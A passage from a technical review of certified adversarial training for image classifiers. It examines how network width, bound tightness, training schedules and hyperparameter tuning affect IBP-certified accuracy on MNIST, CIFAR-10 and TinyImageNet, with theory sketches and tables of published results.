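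Training may also have been too short, especially for the widest networks. In the theorem's network, one SGD step with learning rate η moves a neuron by at most about η(‖x‖ + ε√d)/√m. Combining this with the distance that the neurons must move gives a minimum number of steps before IBP can certify a typical digit:

steps ≥ εd√m / (√(2π) η (‖x‖ + ε√d)²)

At ε = 0.04, making up the initial deficit takes at least 2.5/η steps for a width of 500 and 32/η for a width of 80,000, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is at least 250 steps for the narrow network and 3,200 for the wide one. If each batch has 100 images, 70 epochs are about 8,000 steps, so the deficit takes up at least 40% of the wide network's training. Comparing networks at a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of epochs therefore disadvantages wide ones.

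The choice of optimiser can matter just as much. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that attack-based training on MNIST at ε = 0.4 seems infeasible from random weights. The failed attempts used SGD and Adam with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, batch sizes from 16 to 10,000, and a larger network, ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues succeeded at the same fixed radius using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the lowest rate in the earlier search. Their network resisted the training attack on 91% of test images. The architectures differed too, but even many failed runs don't prove that training at a given radius is infeasible.

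Large radii also make the loss less smooth. Liu and colleagues show that in attack-based training the gradient can jump when a small weight change moves the worst-case input, and that the possible jump grows in proportion to ε. IBP has a similar problem. Its gradient contains the term ε sign(w_r), so one coordinate of the gradient jumps by 2ε whenever a weight crosses zero. With a fixed learning rate, small weights may keep crossing zero.

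Finally, one hidden layer may not be enough. The construction that certifies any dataset up to the radius where boxes touch needs two, and nobody has shown that a network with one can certify all 11,379 images at ε = 0.04.

### Why training may collapse at larger radii

Wang and colleagues conjecture that λ0 becomes very small at large radii, but they don't report any measurements of it. Counting the active neurons at the start of training suggests how λ0 could become that small.

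A neuron that supports the correct label is active, and receives a gradient, only if w_r·x exceeds ε‖w_r‖₁. For a typical digit, this gives the following averages:

| Radius ε | Share of supporting neurons active | Number active, width 2,000 | Number active, width 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 47% | 470 | 19,000 |
| 0.04 | 0.4% | 4 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 0.05% | 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.1 | Less than a billionth | 0 | 0 |

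At ε = 0.1, almost every neuron is active only for images of the class it opposes. Reducing the neuron's output lowers the loss on those images, so every update reduces it. Because 2s and 5s overlap, this also weakens the neuron's response to the class it supports. This can continue until the neurons are inactive for every image. No gradient is then left to reactivate them, and the network gives the same answer to every image.

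On this account, the collapse should occur at a radius between 0.05 and 0.1, within the range used in the experiment. Multiplying all the initial weights by the same number doesn't change the table. Width helps only slightly. The radius at which a typical digit has one active supporting neuron rises from about 0.046 at a width of 2,000 to about 0.061 at 80,000. If the account is right, increasing the radius gradually should prevent the collapse, because at ε = 0 half of the supporting neurons are active and can adapt to the digits before the intervals widen.

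The calculation is rough and doesn't rule out the conjecture about λ0, since the same imbalance between supporting and opposing neurons also makes λ0 small. But it agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that attack-based training fails when every neuron in a layer is off for all training examples, and that this usually happens in narrow networks at large radii.

### The smallest widths that worked

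Experiments with attack-based training come closest to measuring a minimum width. Mądry and colleagues started with a convolutional network whose layers had 2 filters, 4 filters and 64 hidden units, and repeatedly doubled all three numbers. At ε = 0.3, the small networks gave every input the same answer. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) reports the same result for the three smallest networks in a series, although the third reached more than 99% accuracy with standard training.

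*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) reports robust training accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 of 11.7% for a network with 8 and 16 filters and 256 hidden units, and 99.3% for one 1.5 times as wide. The smallest width that works therefore lies between these two, at least for this training recipe.

Liu and colleagues happened to use networks with the same numbers of filters and hidden units, at a larger radius:

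| Filters and hidden units | ε = 0.3, fixed | ε = 0.4, fixed | ε = 0.4, raised gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 and 128 | – | Fails | Works |
| 8, 16 and 256 | Fails | Fails | Works |
| 12, 24 and 384 | Works | – | – |
| 32, 64 and 1,024 | – | Works | Works |

When the radius was raised gradually during training, a network only a third as wide as the smallest one that succeeded at ε = 0.3 worked at ε = 0.4. The ε = 0.4 results are for test images, which makes the success more impressive. Mądry and colleagues had attributed the collapse to too little capacity, arguing that a small network must sacrifice ordinary accuracy to gain any robustness. At these sizes, the better explanation is that robust weights exist but training at a fixed radius doesn't find them. Liu and colleagues make this argument and add that pruning large robust networks can also produce small robust ones.

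On CIFAR-10, robust training accuracy rises with width without a sharp threshold. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports that a 34-layer residual network reached 64% robust training accuracy at ε = 8/255 at its base width, 80% at twice that width, 97% at five times and 99.6% at ten times. The smallest width that reaches 90% is therefore between two and five times the base width, and the smallest that reaches 99% is between five and ten times.

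Certified training lacks even a rough threshold of this kind. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which used a different certified bound from IBP, reported a certified test error of only 6.5% at ε = 0.1 for even its narrowest MNIST network.

Guaranteed widths are much closer to the widths that work when the data has a special structure. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* proves that attack-based training reaches a robust training error close to zero with a width proportional to n. Each input consists of several patches, one of which carries the class signal while the others contain random noise. The attacker can change only the signal, so the network can fit the training set by memorising the noise. In a simulation with 20 examples and 10 filters, robust accuracy was 100% on the training set and 17.5% on new data. The guarantee relies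 on this restriction on the attacker and on a smoother activation than the ReLU.

### An experiment that would measure the growth

To measure how the required width grows, an experiment would have to vary n, d and ε separately and find the smallest successful width for each combination. The experiments in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* are a useful model, although they used standard training. They varied the input dimension, the number of examples and the width (from 100 to 8,000).

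Success could mean that IBP certifies every training example in at least nine of ten runs with different random weights, which corresponds to q = 0.1. Each width would need its own learning rate, and training should continue until the loss stops falling. Otherwise wide networks would do worse in the search just because they train slowly. Running each experiment with both a fixed and a gradually rising radius would show how much of the required width is due to the schedule.

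Random inputs with coordinates of ±1/√d and coin-toss labels would be a good first dataset. As long as n is well below d², λ0 at ε = 0 stays above roughly 1/4, so adding examples changes little besides n. Hand-set weights can also certify such data with one neuron per example when the inputs are nearly orthogonal and ε is below 7/(16√d). If a network with thresholds and at least n neurons fails under these conditions, the cause must be the training. A second series could use the 2s and 5s, shrinking the images to 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 pixels to vary d while roughly preserving the angles between them.

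Testing even a small range of n would distinguish the theories. If n rises from 100 to 800 with λ0 fixed, the theorem's sufficient width grows about 17 million-fold, while a width proportional to n grows eightfold. The researchers should also record λ0, how far the neurons move, and the error under a strong attack. If λ0 fell at the radii where training fails, that would support the conjecture of Wang and colleagues. If the attack error were low but the certified error stayed high, loose interval bounds would be the more likely obstacle.

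## Does widening help certified training in practice?

Widening usually helps, but only a little. On standard image benchmarks, making networks two to four times the usual width raises the share of test images certified by about 0.4 percentage points on average. Better tuning at the usual width has sometimes raised it by several points. Widening helps much more when the original network is very narrow.

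### Width and depth on the training set

In one experiment, Mao and colleagues measured almost the same quantity as the theory describes. They trained seven-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with plain IBP at ε = 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. As the width rose from half to 16 times the usual value, this share kept rising, but by less and less. The number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the square of the width, so the widest network had roughly 1,000 times as many as the narrowest. Mao and colleagues report the results only as a graph, which shows no sudden threshold.

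As depth increased from 3 to 13 layers, the certified share peaked at seven layers and then fell, although deeper networks can represent more functions. Tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose. Mao and colleagues take the rise as a sign that training had to constrain the weights of the deepest networks more strongly. This fits their theory of random weights, in which interval bounds loosen exponentially with depth but only in proportion to √m with width m.

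### Width and test accuracy

Mao and colleagues also widened the seven-layer network and measured certified accuracy on test images with a complete verifier. They trained it with plain IBP, SABR and IBP-R. SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box chosen by an attack. IBP-R trains on attacked inputs and uses interval bounds only as an extra penalty.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Widths compared | Certified accuracy | Change (points) |
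|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 1× and 4× | 98.10% → 98.23% | +0.13 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 1× and 4× | 98.20% → 98.32% | +0.12 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 1× and 4× | 93.26% → 93.35% | +0.09 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 1× and 4× | 93.38% → 93.85% | +0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 1× and 2× | 55.85% → 56.18% | +0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 1× and 2× | 60.87% → 62.03% | +1.16 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 1× and 2× | 62.84% → 63.28% | +0.44 |
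| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 1× and 2× | 34.17% → 33.98% | −0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 1× and 2× | 34.12% → 34.95% | +0.83 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 1× and 2× | 19.46% → 19.92% | +0.46 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 1× and 2× | 21.21% → 21.36% | +0.15 |

Widening improved certified accuracy in every setting except IBP at 8/255, although the paper's text reports an improvement in all settings. On TinyImageNet, halving the usual width lowered certified accuracy by about 0.7 points with either method.

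Most of these changes are small enough to be noise. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated training runs with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, and only two of the eleven changes are larger than that. The overall direction is more convincing than any single row, since ten or more increases out of eleven would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time if the direction of each change were a coin toss.

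The gains are much larger for a network that starts out narrow. Mao and colleagues trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST at ε = 0.1. With 100, 200 and 400 neurons per layer, certified accuracy was 67.7%, 73.8% and 79.9%, so each doubling removed about a fifth of the certified errors. All three networks are narrower than the 784-pixel input. As shown earlier, layers this narrow can force looser interval bounds, so these networks may have had more to gain from extra neurons. But the convolutional network of ordinary width certifies 98.1% at the same radius, so architecture matters more here than a fourfold change in width.

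Some neurons in a trained network are inactive, so its nominal width can be misleading. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, measured the share of neurons that an unperturbed image activates. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, two newer methods left fewer neurons active than plain IBP did, yet had higher certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, the same methods left more neurons active than IBP did. Inactive neurons are therefore not always a sign of wasted width, although IBP may deactivate too many at large radii.

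### How much of the effect is tuning?

In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues criticised how researchers compare IBP-based methods. Every method has settings that trade accuracy on unperturbed images against certified accuracy, but most papers report results for only one choice of settings, often tuned by hand. Kaulen and colleagues instead ran an automatic search of 300 training runs for each method and benchmark. They kept the networks on the Pareto front, where any network that beat another on one measure did worse on the other.

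For several methods, the search gained far more than doubling the width had. On TinyImageNet, the original SABR paper reported 20.5% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues reached 28.9% with the same method and a network of ordinary width, while doubling the width had added 0.15 points. Mao and colleagues describe one training schedule per dataset, not one tuned for each width, so their comparisons may partly reflect which width the schedule suited.

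Kaulen and colleagues tested this by running their search separately for several architectures on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The wide seven-layer network did very well over the whole range of trade-offs, but with SABR, the ordinary-width network still made up more than half of the Pareto front, especially where certified accuracy was highest. Some five-layer networks also appeared on the fronts for other methods. The verifier had 300 seconds per image in this experiment instead of 1,000, which they note may favour smaller networks.

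They also object to tuning on the test set, a common practice they followed in their main experiments to keep the results comparable. When they tuned on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images instead, every method did worse at 2/255. They conclude that published figures overstate how well these networks do on new images. Holding out those images may also have left fewer to train on, which could explain part of the drop.

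### Current certified accuracies

The following results are for seven-layer ReLU networks of the usual width. Melis and colleagues train each network so that its predictions on attacked inputs match those of an attack-trained network on the unperturbed inputs, and they add the IBP loss. For Kaulen and colleagues, the table gives the highest certified accuracy among the configurations they list.

| Benchmark | Plain IBP, Mao, Balauca and Vechev | Melis and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
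|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.26% | 98.53% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.80% | 93.98% | 94.00% (IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99% | 65.08% | 64.54% (MTL-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28% | 35.84% | 35.35% (IBP) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82% | 28.19% | 30.67% (MTL-IBP) |

MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss. At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius and on TinyImageNet, the newer methods are about 9 to 11 points ahead of plain IBP. At the larger radii, well-tuned IBP is within about half a point of the best ReLU result. A half-point gain from widening is therefore small in absolute terms, but comparable to the gain from several years of work on training methods at those radii.

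Loose bounds explain only part of the remaining error. At 8/255, the attack-trained network that Melis and colleagues start from withstands a strong attack on only 42% of test images, and the certified network reaches 36%. An attack-trained network of this size therefore fails on most images even when no proof of robustness is required.

Slow verification explains a little more. At 2/255, the network of Melis and colleagues withstands the attack on 68.4% of test images, so at most 3.3% of the images are robust but unproved. For the plain IBP network of Mao, Balauca and Vechev, that figure is 0.1%. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark of 60 verification problems from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. A leading verifier had failed to solve some of these problems despite a substantial time budget. Kaulen, who proposed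 the benchmark, calls complete verification a major bottleneck. Worst-case verification time grows exponentially with network size, so a wide network may be more robust than its certified accuracy suggests.

### How far are the training sets from zero certified error?

Papers rarely report certified error on the training set, but the tuning method in *CTBENCH* allows a rough estimate. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found that published settings often led to strong overfitting. They therefore increased a penalty on large weights until performance on the training and validation data roughly matched. If this also holds for certified accuracy, the certified training error of their best networks is close to their test error:

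| Benchmark | Approximate certified training error |
|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 72% |

At the larger radius on CIFAR-10, that is more than 32,000 of the 50,000 training images. Under the theorem's stricter measure, an image counts as certified only if interval bounds are enough to certify it. The difference can be large. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, a complete verifier certified 63.2% of test images, but a fast incomplete one certified only 51.4%.

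Researchers tune for accuracy on new images, so they use the weight penalty to stop the networks from fitting the training set as closely as they could. These errors therefore don't show that the networks are too narrow to fit it. Finding the smallest width that reaches zero certified error would require training without the penalty.

Some images seem to be hard for every method. Mao, Balauca and Vechev compared six certified networks on the 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3. All six failed to certify the same 452 images, whereas independent failures would have almost no images in common. The networks' shared architecture, including its width, may contribute, but the same pattern appeared with other architectures, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the data. For instance, a digit close to one of another class may be impossible for any network to certify at this radius.

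### Does more data help?

Adding training examples can't make the whole training set easier to certify, because a network that certifies the larger set also certifies the smaller one. In the theorem, doubling the number of examples at a fixed radius multiplies the sufficient width by at least 256. More data can still improve accuracy on new images by reducing overfitting. A weaker weight penalty could then be enough, which could let the network use more of its capacity.

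In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024), Altstidl and colleagues added images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to the training set. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved by a few percentage points, but it scaled differently with the amount of data than in attack-based training. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), Hu and colleagues argue that networks with a constrained Lipschitz constant tend to underfit, so they added capacity in the form of large dense layers, as well as generated images. Their overall gain combines both changes and doesn't measure the effect of either one alone.

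Much of this evidence comes from Lipschitz-constrained networks, which are certified differently from networks trained with IBP. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes how these networks provide a certified radius by design, without a separate verifier. The radius follows from the Lipschitz constant, not from intervals that extra neurons could widen, so evidence about width and data from these networks may not apply to IBP.

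The radii aren't directly comparable either. A common benchmark for Lipschitz-constrained networks on CIFAR-10 uses an ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255. The largest box inside that ball has ε of about 0.65/255, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. A network certified on the ball may therefore fail on a box with ε = 2/255.

Some Lipschitz-constrained networks do certify boxes. Melis and colleagues list one called SortNet, which reaches 40.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 4.5 points above their own ReLU network. But it is about 8 points behind that network at 2/255 and about 10 points behind on TinyImageNet. So at 8/255, changing the architecture can help more than widening the usual one has.

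### Width in attack-based training

Wu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about width in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). They studied attack-based training and split robust accuracy into accuracy on unperturbed images and perturbation stability, which is the share of images on which an attack leaves the prediction unchanged. Wider networks were more accurate on unperturbed images but less stable, so robust accuracy can rise or fall depending on which effect is larger. They recommend a stronger robustness penalty for wider networks.

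Mao and colleagues contrast this with their own finding that width helps certified training, but some of the same pattern appears in their results. When they doubled the width with IBP-R, accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 78.4% to 80.5%, but the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify fell slightly, from 77.6% to 77.1%. This share fell in five of the eleven comparisons above, although certified accuracy fell in only one. So in several cases the wider network certified more images only because it classified more of them correctly. These results are only loosely comparable to those of Wu and colleagues, because the changes are small and a certificate is a stricter test than withstanding an attack.

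*Robustness in Deep Learning: The Good (Width), the Bad (Depth), and the Ugly (Initialization)* (Zhu et al., 2022) studies the average effect of a perturbation instead of the worst case. It proves that extra width improves this average robustness in overparameterised networks but harms it in underparameterised ones. The effect of depth depends on the initial weights, and in the lazy regime depth helps under one common initialisation and hurts under two others. Like the CIFAR-10 experiments, these results favour width over depth in many cases. But a network can be robust on average even when a perturbation in one direction changes its prediction, so the theory doesn't explain certified accuracy.

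### Could tighter bounds replace width?

Tighter bounds could reduce the need for width because they can certify weights that interval bounds can't, and because training with them starts with a smaller deficit. Linear relaxation, the most common alternative to IBP, bounds each ReLU over its interval with one straight line above and another below. The bounds remain functions of the input, so effects that cancel in the real network can also cancel in the calculation.

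The three-neuron network at the start shows the difference. At ε = 0.2, its first two neurons are on throughout the box, so a linear relaxation computes their difference exactly, as x₁. The third neuron's input z = x₂ − x₁ lies between −0.6 and 0.2. On that interval, the line (z + 0.6)/4 lies on or above the ReLU. The margin is therefore at least

(x₁ − (x₂ − x₁ + 0.6)/4)/√3

This is smallest over the box at (0.4, 0.6), where it equals 0.2/√3 ≈ 0.12. That is the true worst-case margin, whereas IBP gave −0.35.

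The relative advantage of linear relaxation over IBP shrinks as the radius grows. For a typical MNIST digit and the theorem's untrained network with 80,000 neurons, the average certified margin at ε = 0.001 is about −1.6 with a standard linear relaxation and −88 with IBP. At ε = 0.04, the margins are about −1,250 and −3,540. The relaxation is inexact only for neurons whose interval contains zero, which are few at the smaller radius but nearly all at the larger one. The errors from these neurons add up as they do in IBP, so the deficit still grows with √m in very wide networks.

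*Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found a similar dependence on the radius in trained networks. The paper compares IBP with two tighter methods, CAP and CROWN-IBP. CAP uses linear relaxations throughout, while CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation for the final bound. The paper also introduces a new method. The table gives the share of test images that each method failed to certify with its own bounds.

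| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CAP | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.5% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.5% | 16.3% | 47.9% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.4% | 50.2% | 48.5% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.0% | 75.4% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 78.3% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 77.9% |

(The CIFAR-10 rows are for the smaller of two networks.)

The tighter methods do better than IBP at small radii and worse at large ones. Lee and colleagues attribute the reversal to how smoothly the loss changes with the weights. During training at 8/255, CAP and CROWN-IBP had lower losses than IBP while the radius was still small, but their gradients changed more from step to step. By the time the radius reached its target, IBP had a lower loss than both. Jovanović and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, also attribute the reversal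 to optimisation, arguing that tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous and overly sensitive to the weights.

In CROWN-IBP, the lower line has slope 1 if the neuron's interval extends further above zero than below, and slope 0 otherwise, so a tiny weight change can switch the slope and make the bound jump. IBP always uses flat lines, whose heights change continuously with the weights. Lee and colleagues choose the slope of the lower line with one gradient step that tightens the bound. This sets many slopes to zero and makes the loss smoother, so their method performs well at both small and large radii.

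The best evidence that tighter bounds can make up for a smaller network comes from small networks at small radii. Mao and colleagues cite a result for COLT, a method that uses linear relaxations and no interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a four-layer network reached a certified accuracy of 60.7% with COLT and 51.3% with IBP. Even the seven-layer network of double width reached only 56.2% with IBP. At 8/255, the four-layer network did better with IBP (31.0%) than with COLT (26.7%).

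Training wide networks also takes more compute with tighter bounds. CAP is slow and needs a lot of memory, and Lee and colleagues give no results for it on their larger CIFAR-10 network. None of these experiments varied width and the type of bound together, so they don't show how many fewer neurons would be needed with a tighter bound.
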